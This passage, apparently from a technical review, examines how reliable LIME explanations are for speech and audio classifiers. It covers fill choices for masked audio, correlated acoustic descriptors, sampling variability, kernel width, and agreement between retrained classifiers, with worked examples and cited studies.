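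García-Peguinho and colleagues call a fill neutral only if it leaves every class at a confidence of 0.5. A classifier trained to give most classes low confidence will rarely produce that output. But the fills in the table also fail a looser standard, because they make the classifiers detect particular sounds.

LIME rarely replaces the whole clip, so the researchers also tested partial masks. They divided each spectrogram into 25 blocks, redrew the block boundaries 300 times and used 32 masks each time, which gave 9,600 altered copies per clip. Each copy kept about half of the clip on average.

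If the effects of the blocks added up, keeping 2.5 percent of the clip would move the correct class's score about 2.5 percent of the way from its fully filled value to its original value. In AST, the score moved about 52 percent of the way with the noise fill and 36 percent with the mean fill. One reason may be that both fills are made from the clip's own spectrum, so they retain some of the evidence.

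### Changes that a single score does not show

The study's main measurement uses all the classes at once. García-Peguinho and colleagues converted each confidence $q$ into a logit, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, which is 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. The 527 logits for one copy are the coordinates of a point. The axis is the line between the points for the fully filled clip and the original clip. If restoring parts of the clip only moved the output from the filled state towards the original, the points for all partly masked copies would lie on that line.

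Two classes are enough to show what happens when a copy leaves the line. Take a made-up classifier with these logits, and confidences in brackets:

| Copy | Angry | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| Fully filled | −2 (0.12) | −2 (0.12) |
| Half kept | 0 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) |
| Original | 2 (0.88) | −2 (0.12) |

The axis runs from (−2, −2) to (2, −2), so it is $d=(4,0)$. The half-kept copy lies at a displacement of $\Delta=(2,2)$ from the filled one. Its position along the axis, $\tau$, and its distance from the axis, $d_\perp$, are

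$$\tau=\frac{\Delta\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}=\frac{8}{16}=0.5,\qquad d_\perp=\lVert\Delta-\tau d\rVert=\lVert(0,2)\rVert=2$$

The copy is exactly halfway along the axis, as a linear surrogate would predict. But it has also moved 2 units sideways, because the classifier scores the mixture of speech and fill as sad, although it scores neither as sad alone. The total displacement is $\sqrt{8}\approx2.83$, so the off-axis part is 2/2.83, or 71 percent of it. If LIME explained "angry" from its logit, it would record −2, 0 and 2, which are evenly spaced and don't show the sideways movement.

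Across the nine combinations of classifier and fill, the off-axis part averaged 41 to 77 percent of the length of the total displacement. The on-axis and off-axis percentages don't add up to 100 because the two parts are at right angles. In the example, each part is 71 percent of the total, and a copy with an off-axis part of 77 percent still has an on-axis part of about 64 percent.

The sideways movement can still affect LIME's weights, particularly when a classifier's confidences must sum to 1, as in many emotion classifiers. With the logits above and only these two classes, the confidence in "angry" would be 0.50 for the filled copy, 0.50 for the half-kept copy and 0.98 for the original. If the "sad" logit had stayed at −2, the half-kept copy would have scored 0.88. LIME's weights would therefore show the kept half contributing nothing to "angry", although it did contribute and the rise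 in "sad" cancelled the effect.

LIME's exposure to off-axis movement depends on the classifier. AST had the smallest off-axis share, 41 to 53 percent, and its off-axis movement generally shrank as copies kept more of the clip. LIME gives those copies the most weight, which reduces its exposure. In both PANNs versions, the share was 67 to 77 percent, and the movement peaked when about half of the clip was masked. Most copies are masked by about that much when each unit is kept with a probability of one half.

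García-Peguinho and colleagues did not compute any LIME weights, so their percentages are not error rates for explanations. They avoided scoring explanations because such tests usually depend on a fill themselves. Their classifiers recognise general sounds, and only two of the 22 classes were kinds of speech. An emotion classifier has no class for mains hum, so a hum can only affect its scores for emotions, and this study doesn't show which emotion that would be.

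### How far LIME's rankings change with the fill

Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, computed the weights for a neural network that detects singing. They divided each excerpt into ten time segments or ten frequency bands and compared five fills for the removed parts: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average value, and noise. Each explanation used 70,000 altered copies, enough to keep sampling noise low for most fills. In seven of eight excerpts, no segment or band was among the top three under all five fills. Some of this disagreement may come from the dataset's lowest value, which gave unstable results even with 70,000 copies. The rankings still depended on the fill in a larger comparison of the other four, on 1,800 excerpts.

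The researchers then built excerpts with singing in known places by putting three vocal segments among seven instrumental ones. They kept the 656 excerpts in which the network detected singing and checked whether LIME's top three segments were the vocal ones.

| Fill | All three found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Average value in the excerpt | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
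| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |

Three segments picked at random would all be correct in 0.8 percent of excerpts, and at least two in 18 percent. LIME did far better than chance with every fill, but it got all three segments right almost five times as often with the best fill as with the worst. The nearly silent fill did worst, which is a reason to be wary of silence as a default.

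These results come from one music network, and the artificial excerpts differ from the songs it was trained on. The results also depend on the network detecting singing from the segments that contain it. This is likely for singing, but in speech used to detect depression, nobody can mark which segments of a sentence contain the depression.

The problem can be severe in image classifiers. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of a photograph pushed classifiers towards unrelated classes and made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example in which masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible.

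Researchers measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class on altered and original inputs:

$$B=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of altered inputs that the classifier assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the same share for the original inputs. If an emotion classifier assigns a quarter of its recordings to each of four emotions, but labels 70 percent of the half-silenced copies "sad" and 10 percent as each of the others, then $B$ is about 0.45. A value of zero means that the fill did not change the overall mix of predicted classes. The calculation uses the scores that LIME already collects, plus one run on each original, so an analyst can compare fills before interpreting the weights.

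### Training on masked spectrograms

Park, Chan and colleagues (2019) introduced SpecAugment to make speech recognisers more robust. During training, it blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency without changing the correct answer. A network trained on many such examples should be less likely to treat a gap as evidence for any class.

Training PANNs with SpecAugment lowered the network's confidence in "silence" for a fully silent input from 0.327 to 0.035. It also roughly halved the clip-level variation in off-axis movement under the zero fill, from 14.6 to 7.5, but made little difference under the mean and noise fills. The network therefore learned to tolerate only gaps filled with zeros, and not completely, since it still predicted "music" for a silent input.

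An analyst who wants to fill the removed parts of a recording with the same value used in training has to check what "zero" meant in training. In a waveform, zeros are silence. Park and colleagues shifted their log spectrograms to have a mean of zero, so their blank areas are at the average level. Without that shift, zero in a log spectrogram can be louder than the quiet parts of the recording, as Mishra, Benetos and colleagues point out. *A Study On Data Augmentation In Voice Anti-Spoofing* (2021) compares training with zeros and training with the average value of each feature, so the name of a training technique may not be enough to identify the fill value.

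Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning in *SPES*, a method for explaining speech recognition and translation. They set masked patches of the spectrogram to the average energy of the utterance because the models were trained on spectrograms with the same kind of patch. This is a good argument when the analyst knows how the classifier was trained, but it helps little with a classifier that takes raw sound and was never trained on audio with gaps.

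### Choosing a fill for speech

Replacing parts of the audio with silence is reasonable for spoken commands, since people pause between words. Silence and room noise are both poor choices for health tasks if pauses are among the cues, because room noise without speech is also a pause.

Filling masked segments with the average level leaves no silent gap, and it did best in the singing experiment. But it preserves the speaker's average spectrum. If a classifier detects illness from a hoarse or breathy voice, the fill may contain much of that cue, and the masked segments will get weights that are too small. Random noise scaled to the same spectrum has the same problem. Plain white noise avoids it but can make the neighbouring words harder to recognise.

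The usual way to alter a frequency band is to remove it, as Hjuler and colleagues did. Removing everything above 4 kHz makes audio sound somewhat like a telephone call, which may well have been in the classifier's training data. Removing only the band from 2 to 3 kHz produces a sound that hardly any microphone or phone line would. The weight of this middle band may therefore include more of the classifier's response to unusual input. Hjuler and colleagues did not compare removal with other ways of altering a band.

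A more ambitious option is to generate replacement speech. Realistic replacements have worked well for text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces LIME's random word deletions with fluent rewrites and reports scores 34 to 135 percent better than standard LIME's. Software can already fill gaps in speech. The system in *Transient Noise Removal via Diffusion-based Speech Inpainting* (2025) preserves the speaker's pitch and acoustic surroundings, but it does worse when it has to guess the missing words.

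If the classifier detects sadness from low pitch, and a generator replaces the removed words with speech at the same low pitch, LIME gives every word a weight near zero. A generated fill can show whether the particular words mattered, but it is a poor way to test the effect of the voice unless the analyst can set the generator to change the voice.

### Acoustic descriptors that no voice could produce

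When the classifier takes a table of acoustic descriptors, LIME normally draws each replacement value independently, even though the descriptors are far from independent. *Towards Interpretable Emotion Recognition* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2025) uses a standard set of 6,373 descriptors derived from only 130 basic measurements over time. Each measurement yields many descriptors, including averages, extremes and several quantiles.

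When LIME draws each descriptor's value independently, it can give a speaker a lower pitch quartile of 210 Hz and an upper quartile of 120 Hz, which is impossible by definition. Two nearly identical descriptors should almost always fall in the same one of LIME's four value ranges, but independent draws put them there only a quarter of the time. With five such pairs, only about one copy in a thousand is realistic in this respect. The classifier still scores the rest, although nothing in its training determined what those scores should be.

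Sampling can mislead even when the descriptors are independent. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) examines models that follow different rules in different regions of the data, and shows that LIME has trouble finding the features that matter in a given region. For example, a classifier might use only jitter for low voices and only speaking rate for high ones, so that high jitter adds 0.4 to a low voice's score and slow speech adds 0.4 to a high voice's. LIME could be applied to a low-voiced speaker with high jitter and slow speech, splitting each descriptor into two equally likely ranges and counting all copies equally.

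Half of the altered copies have a high voice, so LIME averages over both rules. Jitter and speaking rate each get a weight of 0.2, although speaking rate has no effect on this speaker's score. Pitch, which decides which rule applies, gets zero. A high-voiced speaker with the same jitter and speaking rate would get the same three weights, so the two speakers' rankings would agree perfectly even though the classifier used a different cue for each. Giving more weight to copies near the original reduces the error but does not generally remove it.

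### Descriptors that share a weight

Correlated descriptors also distort rankings. Kaloga and Kodrasi describe two patterns in the importance scores built into classifiers. Either one descriptor in a correlated group gets all the importance, even though the others are equally informative, or the importance is spread so thinly across the group that no descriptor looks important. LIME weights can show both patterns.

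Suppose a classifier's score is

$$f=0.25A+0.25B+0.30C$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two nearly identical measures of pitch variability and $C$ is speaking rate. Each is 1 when the value is in the speaker's own range and 0 otherwise. LIME returns the weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, so speaking rate ranks first. Together, though, the two measures of pitch variability carry 0.50.

A second classifier with the rule $0.50A+0.30C$ would give almost every real speaker the same score as the first, because $A$ and $B$ nearly always match. However, LIME would rank pitch variability first for the second classifier. The rankings differ only because some altered copies have $A$ and $B$ disagreeing, which rarely happens in real voices.

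The distortion is worse when the coefficients have opposite signs. If the rule contains $0.6A-0.5B$, both descriptors get large weights and may top a ranking by mean absolute weight, even though they nearly cancel on real voices and together contribute about 0.1.

The simplest remedy is to have LIME mask $A$ and $B$ together as one unit, pitch variability, which then gets the full 0.50 and ranks first. But the analyst can no longer see separate weights for the features in a group, and has to decide which features to group. Larger groups also tend to get larger weights because masking them removes more, so a different grouping can change what ranks first. It is best to choose the groups before looking at any weights.

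Conditional sampling keeps the altered copies realistic by drawing replacement values that fit the values left unchanged. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proved that two models that agree on all realistic inputs receive the same attributions if the conditional sampling is exact. The two classifiers above would therefore get essentially the same ranking.

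With conditional sampling, the ranking would still be misleading. When LIME masks $A$ but keeps $B$, the replacement for $A$ matches $B$ and the score hardly moves. The score drops by 0.50 only when both are masked. If every masked copy of the audio counts equally, $A$ and $B$ each get 0.25 for either classifier, and speaking rate still ranks first at 0.30. With five nearly identical features instead of two, each would get about 0.03. Conditional sampling also gives $B$ a weight in the second classifier, which never uses it. Some researchers accept this because $B$ carries the same information as $A$, while others want weights only for features the model uses.

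The method also needs a good model of how all the descriptors vary together. A set of 88 descriptors has 3,828 pairwise correlations, but the depression interviews that Jouaiti and Ma used come from only 275 people. Lin and colleagues warn that estimating such a model is complex and prone to error. They show that replacement values can change quickly between similar inputs when descriptors are strongly correlated. For two normally distributed descriptors on a standard scale, their limit on the rate of change rises from about 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5 to about 5 at 0.99. Two speakers with similar voices could therefore get quite different weights.

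Another way to keep descriptors consistent is to alter the recording and measure all the descriptors again. Pastor and colleagues changed pitch and speed in the audio, and applying the same idea here would change $A$ and $B$ together. However, the result describes the effect of changing the voice and cannot be divided among the columns of the table.

### Correcting the scores and comparing fills

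Two remedies can be used with both sound and descriptors. Sridhar and colleagues correct the classifier's outputs instead of its inputs, by fitting a linear adjustment to the logits so that altered inputs tend to receive the same class as the originals. For four emotions, the adjustment has only 20 parameters, and the classifier itself doesn't change. On medical images, text and tables, it often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did. They did not try it on audio, and it can correct only shifts that a linear adjustment of the logits can capture.

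The other remedy is to repeat the analysis with several fills, using the same masks each time so that only the fill differs. Three fills need three times as many classifier runs. If a unit's rank changes with the fill, any report that calls the unit important should name the fill. Agreement between fills is less conclusive, because different fills can share a fault. For example, silence and room noise both lengthen a pause, so both could give a word a misleading negative weight.

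## Repeating the analysis with new samples and retrained classifiers

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same recording and classifier rarely give identical weights. Before interpreting a difference between two fills, speakers or classifiers, an analyst needs to know how much the weights vary when only the masks change.

Patel (2026) shows why in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest to predict income from census records, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age group before passing it to the forest. Patel tested six versions, with three, five or ten groups and two ways of setting the boundaries. In four of them, LIME's weight for age changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME on the original ages. Each run used 5,000 altered copies. This test is slightly too strict because Patel used the same random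 samples with and without the age groups but different samples for the repeat runs, so a real effect could be smaller than the variation between repeats.

### Why new masks change the weights

A trained classifier normally gives the same audio the same score every time, so the variation in the weights comes entirely from the masks. If the effects of the units added up, the surrogate would fit every copy exactly, and almost any set of masks would give the same weights. The weights vary because the surrogate fits imperfectly and each set of masks produces a different mix of errors.

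When all copies count equally and there are many more copies than units, the standard error of a weight (its typical variation from run to run) is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}(w_j)\approx\frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the typical size of the surrogate's error and $N$ is the number of copies. Using four times as many copies halves the variation.

In the three-word example, where words 1 and 3 count only together, the surrogate is off by 0.05 on every copy, so the standard error of each weight is 0.01 with 100 copies and about 0.003 with 1,000. Both are far smaller than word 2's weight of 0.6, so word 2 always ranks first. Words 1 and 3 have the same true weight, 0.1, so chance decides which of them ranks higher, however many copies LIME uses.

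Dividing a recording more finely makes the ranking less stable, because each unit's weight shrinks while the standard error does not. Suppose the weights add up to 0.8 and the surrogate is typically off by 0.1. With 1,000 copies, each weight's standard error is about 0.006. Eight frequency bands would have an average weight of 0.1, easily large enough to measure. A three-second recording cut into 10-millisecond segments would have 300 units with an average weight of 0.0027, less than half the standard error. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that weight would take more than half a million copies.

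Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how finer units affect LIME's rankings for a classifier of scanned documents. They put boxes around the text, divided the rest of the page into a grid, and ran LIME repeatedly. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation fell from 0.84 with a grid of 16 cells to 0.76 with 100 cells and 0.62 with 300. The surrogate's fit did not reveal this decline, since the share of variance it explained rose slightly, from 0.24 to 0.29, between the grids of 100 and 300 cells.

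Longer inputs have a similar effect. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, explained text classifiers' predictions using 1,000 to 7,000 copies and compared the results with an explanation from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82 and 84 percent on two collections but 71.5 percent on the longer film reviews. Below about 4,000 copies, small changes in the number of copies produced quite different explanations for the reviews.

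The classifier also affects LIME's stability. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applied LIME to predictions from logs of business processes. The correlation between the average length of a log's event sequences and LIME's stability was −0.66 for a neural network but −0.16 for a model built from decision trees. An analyst can learn how many copies a speech classifier needs from a few repeat runs on that classifier, but not from results for documents or event logs.

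### Measuring repeat-run stability

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) gave an early demonstration in *S-LIME* that LIME's feature rankings can change between runs. They trained a random forest to tell benign from malignant breast tumours using 30 measurements, then used LIME to explain its prediction for one patient 100 times. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the patient's measurements and kept the five features chosen by the lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

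The lasso contributes to this instability because it adds features one at a time. At each step it takes the feature most correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained, so a tiny difference can decide which feature gets in and which gets a weight of zero. S-LIME, their modified version, tests whether the leading candidate would probably stay ahead of the runner-up with new samples. If the lead is too small, it estimates how many copies it needs:

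$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the current number of copies, $p$ is the p-value of the lead and $\alpha$ is the required significance level. $Z_p$ and $Z_\alpha$ are the matching cut-off points of the normal distribution. If 1,000 copies give a p-value of 0.20 and the required level is 0.05, S-LIME needs 1,000 × (1.64/0.84)² ≈ 3,800 copies. An exact tie would require infinitely many copies, so the user sets a maximum.

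Zhou and colleagues compared the feature lists from 20 runs using the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For the tumour classifier, standard LIME scored 0.61 on the top feature, 1.0 on the top two and 0.59 on the top five. The same two features were therefore always in the top two, but their order changed between runs. S-LIME, with up to 10,000 copies, scored 1.0 on the top four and 0.85 on the top five.

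The gap was larger for a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points, or 600 features. On the top five features for two patients, standard LIME scored 0.26 and 0.18, while S-LIME scored 1.0 and 0.78 with up to 100,000 copies. A table of acoustic descriptors for every frame of a recording can easily have as many columns.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures of how closely repeated LIME runs agree, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95 percent confidence intervals around each weight overlap between two runs. They applied both to a loan-risk model with 20 features, using ten runs that each kept seven features. Explanations of the same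 customer varied between runs when the kernel width and penalty were poorly chosen.

Both indices can overstate stability. Choosing seven of 20 features at random would give a Variables Stability Index of about 35, and keeping all the features, as an analyst would with only eight frequency bands, automatically gives 100. The Coefficients Stability Index can be high just because noisy weights have wide, overlapping intervals. For most speech analyses, the standard deviation of each weight across runs and the Spearman correlation between rankings are easier to interpret.

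### Kernel width and the penalty

The kernel width $\sigma$, which controls how much influence heavily masked copies have, affects both the meaning of the weights and their stability.

In the three-word example, suppose LIME uses the Euclidean distance, so that $D^2$ is the number of missing words. Without a penalty, words 1 and 3 then each have a weight of

$$w_1=w_3=\frac{0.2}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

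and word 2 has a weight of 0.6 at every width. The last column of the table adds the software's default ridge penalty of 1 and assumes 1,000 copies.

| Kernel width | Influence of a copy with one word missing | Weight of words 1 and 3, no penalty | Weight of word 2, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1 | 0.100 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.146 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.196 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.200 | 0.000008 |

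With a very wide kernel, the weight of word 1 averages its effect over copies with and without word 3. With a very narrow kernel, copies missing a single word determine the result, and the weight approaches 0.2, the drop in score when only word 1 is missing. An analyst can compute this drop exactly, without sampling, by leaving out one word at a time, which takes only four classifier runs here.

The last column shows the drawback of a narrow kernel. It reduces the influence of the altered copies but leaves the penalty the same size, so the penalty dominates and pushes all the weights towards zero.

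*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) identified this as the main cause of LIME's instability on images. With 20 units and a width of 0.25, a copy missing half its units has an influence of about $10^{-70}$, and a copy missing one unit has an influence of about $10^{-7}$. Only about one random copy in 50,000 keeps at least 19 units, so a run of 1,000 copies will probably contain none. The explanation then depends on the few copies that happen to be closest to the original.

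Tan and colleagues tested LIME on 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. At a kernel width of 0.25, the Jaccard index for the top 20 units was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbed copies, so two runs shared roughly 11 of their top 20. Removing the kernel made the explanations more stable when the width was small, while removing only the penalty helped a little.

To fix this, Tan and colleagues build the kernel into the sampling. Their method, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each unit with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and counts all copies equally. It approaches the same weights as LIME but needs far fewer copies, and they report stable explanations with 200 to 400.

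The result at a width of 0.25 is somewhat suspect because, by this formula, GLIME-Binomial would mask a given unit only once in about nine million draws. A few hundred copies would almost always be identical to the original, so all the weights would be zero in every run and would therefore repeat perfectly. At a width of 0.5, where the method does mask units, its Jaccard index was 0.69 with 256 copies and 0.77 with 1,024.

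This account of vanishing influence does not carry over to audio explanations that use the cosine distance. Tan and colleagues set the distance to Euclidean for their experiments. The image software's default is the cosine distance, and audio versions built on it, such as audioLIME, use the same default. For a mask that keeps $k$ of $d$ units, the cosine distance is

$$D=1-\sqrt{k/d}$$

which depends on the share of units kept and not on how many there are. A half-masked copy is at a distance of 0.29. At the default width of 0.25 its influence is about 0.5, whether the recording has eight units or 800. (The software takes the square root of the usual kernel formula, but without the square root the influence would still be 0.25.) An analyst who switches to the Euclidean distance and leaves the width at 0.25 would run into the problem that Tan and colleagues describe.

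The cosine default has a different weakness. It does little to keep the explanation local. With 20 units, about 96 percent of random masks keep between 6 and 14 of them, and the resulting copies have an influence between 0.19 and 0.81. The weights therefore mostly describe how the classifier treats recordings with about half their sound missing.

For tables of acoustic descriptors, the software uses the Euclidean distance with a width of $0.75\sqrt{d}$. This width grows with the number of descriptors, so the influence of a typical copy stays near 0.5 when LIME divides each descriptor into four ranges. However, Amoukou and Brunel explained a random forest with two slightly different widths and found that the weights could be very different. An explanation that omits the distance and the width is therefore hard to reproduce or compare with another.

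### Reducing the variation

When there are few units, the best fix is to run every possible mask once instead of sampling, as Haunschmid and colleagues did with separated sources. Eight frequency bands give only 256 masks, fewer than the 1,000 copies in a typical LIME run, and 12 units give 4,096.

With more units, it helps to run the opposite of every random mask too, keeping exactly the units that the first one masks. If all copies count equally, the errors caused by interactions between two units then cancel. In the three-word example, LIME would return 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 every time. With a kernel, the cancellation is only partial, because a mask and its opposite usually have different influence. Errors from three units that work only together do not cancel.

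Knab and colleagues sort the many published variants of LIME by the step they change, and several recent ones change the sampling. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) choose most of the altered inputs deliberately, using statistical methods for designing experiments. They tested this on a model with one numerical feature, using ten samples per explanation. Averaged over 100 runs, their surrogate followed the model better than standard LIME's at almost all of the 11 test points. They did not test a version for audio, which would have to choose masks instead of numbers.

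*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) addresses cases where random masks rarely produce some of the classifier's possible scores. If a classifier recognises a command only when most of the words are present, nearly all half-masked copies of the recording score close to zero and provide little information about any word's effect. The paper changes the sampling so that higher scores are better represented, and tests this method on photographs.

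Better units can also reduce the variation. For the document classifier, the image software's default segmentation gave an average correlation of 0.43 between runs, compared with 0.93 for boxes around the text. Telnoff and colleagues also found that units matched to the page layout needed fewer copies to give stable results. This is a reason to prefer whole words or coughs to very short segments when explaining speech classifiers, if the task allows it.

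More realistic fills do not necessarily make rankings more stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained each of 100 photographs ten times and measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all runs agree. Standard LIME scored 0.889, while two versions that generate replacement image content scored 0.852 and 0.723.

Fixing the random seed hides the variation without reducing it, because LIME then draws the same masks and makes the same sampling error in every run. In the three-word example with 100 copies, one seed might give word 1 a weight of 0.11 and word 3 a weight of 0.09. Repeating the analysis with that seed would always rank word 1 higher, although the two words have the same effect. Stadler and colleagues note that a variable can even raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next, and a fixed seed would hide that too.

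A shared seed can also create false agreement between recordings. If every recording has eight bands and LIME uses the same masks each time, the same chance imbalance in the masks can raise the same band's rank in every recording. Averaging over more speakers then does not remove the error. Shared masks do help when comparing two fills or two classifiers, because much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. The analyst should still repeat the whole comparison with several seeds.

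### Retraining the same speech classifier

An explanation without sampling error may still change when a developer retrains the classifier. Shen and colleagues measured this for speech by fine-tuning one pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network with nine random seeds for each of three tasks.

For gender and speaker identification, they used 12,040 recordings from 40 speakers in Common Voice, a public collection, and set aside a fifth for testing. For the third task, intent classification, the network had to name the action, object and location in spoken commands from the Fluent Speech Commands dataset. They kept the first layers of the network fixed so that all nine versions passed the same features to the later layers.

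The nine versions were nearly perfect and rarely disagreed. The table shows their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

| Task | Accuracy | Agreement on all test recordings | Agreement where at least one version erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| Speaker | 99.0% | 0.983 | 0.677 |
| Action | 99.7% | 0.997 | 0.520 |
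| Object | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.602 |
| Location | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.591 |

To compare the explanations, Shen and colleagues took the highest-scoring 20 percent of the input for each recording and calculated how much of it two versions had in common:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i(n)\cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|}$$

Here $T_i(n)$ is the top 20 percent for recording $n$ according to the explanation of version $i$, and $N$ is the number of recordings. Nine versions give 36 pairs. Two random selections of 20 percent would overlap by 20 percent on average, so the chance level is about 0.2. In a recording with 300 units, two random selections of 60 would share about 12. The chance level is higher for very short commands. If a command has three words, the top 20 percent has to include at least one word, and two random picks would match a third of the time. Shen and colleagues allowed for this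 by shuffling the scores and recalculating the overlap.

They first had LIME mask 10-millisecond spans with silence, the shortest spans that were feasible to compute. In most conditions, agreement was barely above the shuffled level, whether the input was represented as the waveform, a spectrogram, or the features from the network's first layers.

They also tested three other methods. Feature Ablation removes one unit at a time, while Saliency and Integrated Gradients use the network's gradients. Integrated Gradients generally had the highest agreement, but its agreement was below 0.5 for most tasks. Its highest median was about 0.7, for gender, with a wide spread between pairs.

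Shen and colleagues combined the fine-grained scores by adding them up over 20-millisecond frames or averaging them over words, but agreement on intent classification never rose above 0.6. It was much higher when LIME and Feature Ablation masked whole words from the start. Averaging noisy scores after the analysis leaves much of the noise in place, whereas masking a whole word changes the classifier's score enough for LIME to measure the effect.

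Agreement was lower for location than for action and object, perhaps because more than one word can reveal the location. For gender and speaker identification, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable, even with whole words. These tasks do not depend on particular words, since almost any stretch of speech contains evidence about who is speaking. Shen and colleagues examined only units of time, so their results don't show whether frequency bands or acoustic descriptors would be more reliable.

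### When different explanations may be correct

Shen and colleagues attribute low agreement to the explanation methods because they assume that the nine versions rely on similar features. That assumption is plausible, but low agreement could have at least three other causes.

One possible cause of the disagreement is sampling error. Each LIME explanation used its own random masks, and a recording with hundreds of 10-millisecond units needs an enormous number of masked copies to keep this error small. Repeated LIME explanations of a single version of the classifier could have differed almost as much. Shen and colleagues compared only separately trained versions, so their results can't separate sampling error from the effect of retraining. Sampling error can't explain all the disagreement, though, because the other three methods use no random masks and their agreement was also mostly low to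 moderate.

Another possibility is that the versions really use different cues. Suppose that words 1 and 3 both reveal the speaker's gender, and two classifiers follow the rules

$$f_A(z)=0.5+0.4z_1,\qquad f_B(z)=0.5+0.4z_3$$

Both classifiers give every complete recording a score of 0.9, so no accuracy test on ordinary speech can distinguish them. A perfect explanation would rank word 1 highest for the first classifier and word 3 highest for the second. The low agreement between their top words is therefore correct, because the classifiers rely on different words.

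Shen and colleagues suggest something close to this reading, that gender and speaker classifiers may use redundant clues spread over the whole utterance. The gender classifiers' low agreement on errors also supports this, with a kappa of only 0.356 on recordings where at least one was wrong. But that figure is based on very little data, because each classifier made only two or three mistakes on a test set of about 2,400 recordings.

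*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines models that perform equally well and give the same answer for different reasons. It treats low agreement between their explanations as evidence, but not proof, that their reasons differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* cites earlier work in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations also varied a lot between retrained versions of one model. Integrated Gradients uses no random masks, so its variation must come from the models or from how the method responds to small differences between them.

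The third possibility is that the versions use the same cues in real speech but react differently to silence in the middle of it. Lin and colleagues derived a limit on how far two models' average scores can differ when some features are missing:

$$\delta Q+2B(1-Q)$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest difference between the models on realistic inputs, $Q$ is the share of altered inputs that are realistic, and $B$ is the largest possible score. If two classifiers never differ by more than 0.01 on real speech and only a tenth of the altered inputs are realistic, the limit is about 1.8. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a limit of 1.8 rules nothing out, and near-identical behaviour on real speech doesn't guarantee similar explanations.

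An analyst can separate these causes to some extent. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does so for SHAP by varying the training seed with the explanation settings fixed, then varying the explanation's random sampling with the model fixed. The same design works for LIME. If $r_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between two runs on one classifier and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the correlation between runs on two separately trained ones, then the agreement without sampling error is roughly

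$$r\approx\frac{r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}}$$

If the correlation between classifiers is 0.45 and two runs on the same classifier correlate at only 0.50, the corrected estimate is 0.9, and almost all the disagreement comes from sampling. The correction assumes independent masks and similar noise in both classifiers. It becomes unreliable when $r_{\text{same}}$ is small, so using more copies is better than relying on a large correction.

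To test whether two classifiers use different cues, the analyst can silence the units that rank highest for one classifier and run both on the result. If only that classifier's score falls, the two depend on different parts of the recording, at least when the fill is silence. If both scores fall equally, the difference between their rankings is probably weak evidence that they use different cues. Repeating the test with another fill helps to rule out an unusual reaction to silence.

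Low agreement between the feature rankings of retrained classifiers matters more for general claims than for claims about one classifier. A hospital that uses a particular classifier needs to know what that classifier relies on, and it doesn't matter much if another version would rely on something else. But a claim that "depression classifiers rely on response delay" is about more than one trained model, so a paper that makes it should show that the ranking stays similar after retraining.

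### Choosing the number of copies and repeats

No fixed number of copies suits every classifier. A short pilot can show how many are needed:

1. Fix the units, fill, distance, kernel width and penalty. Decide on $g$, the smallest difference between two weights that would matter for the conclusion.
2. With 12 units or fewer, run every mask once. This removes the sampling error, and the remaining steps for choosing the number of copies are unnecessary.
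3. With more units, pick about 20 recordings that cover the classes and a range of speakers. Run LIME ten times on each with $N_0=1{,}000$ copies and a new seed each time.
4. Calculate the standard deviation $s_w$ of each weight across the ten runs, and take a value from the noisier units. The number of copies needed is roughly $N=8N_0s_w^2/g^2$.
5. Repeat the pilot with that number of copies and new seeds. If the rankings still change noticeably, double the number and try again.
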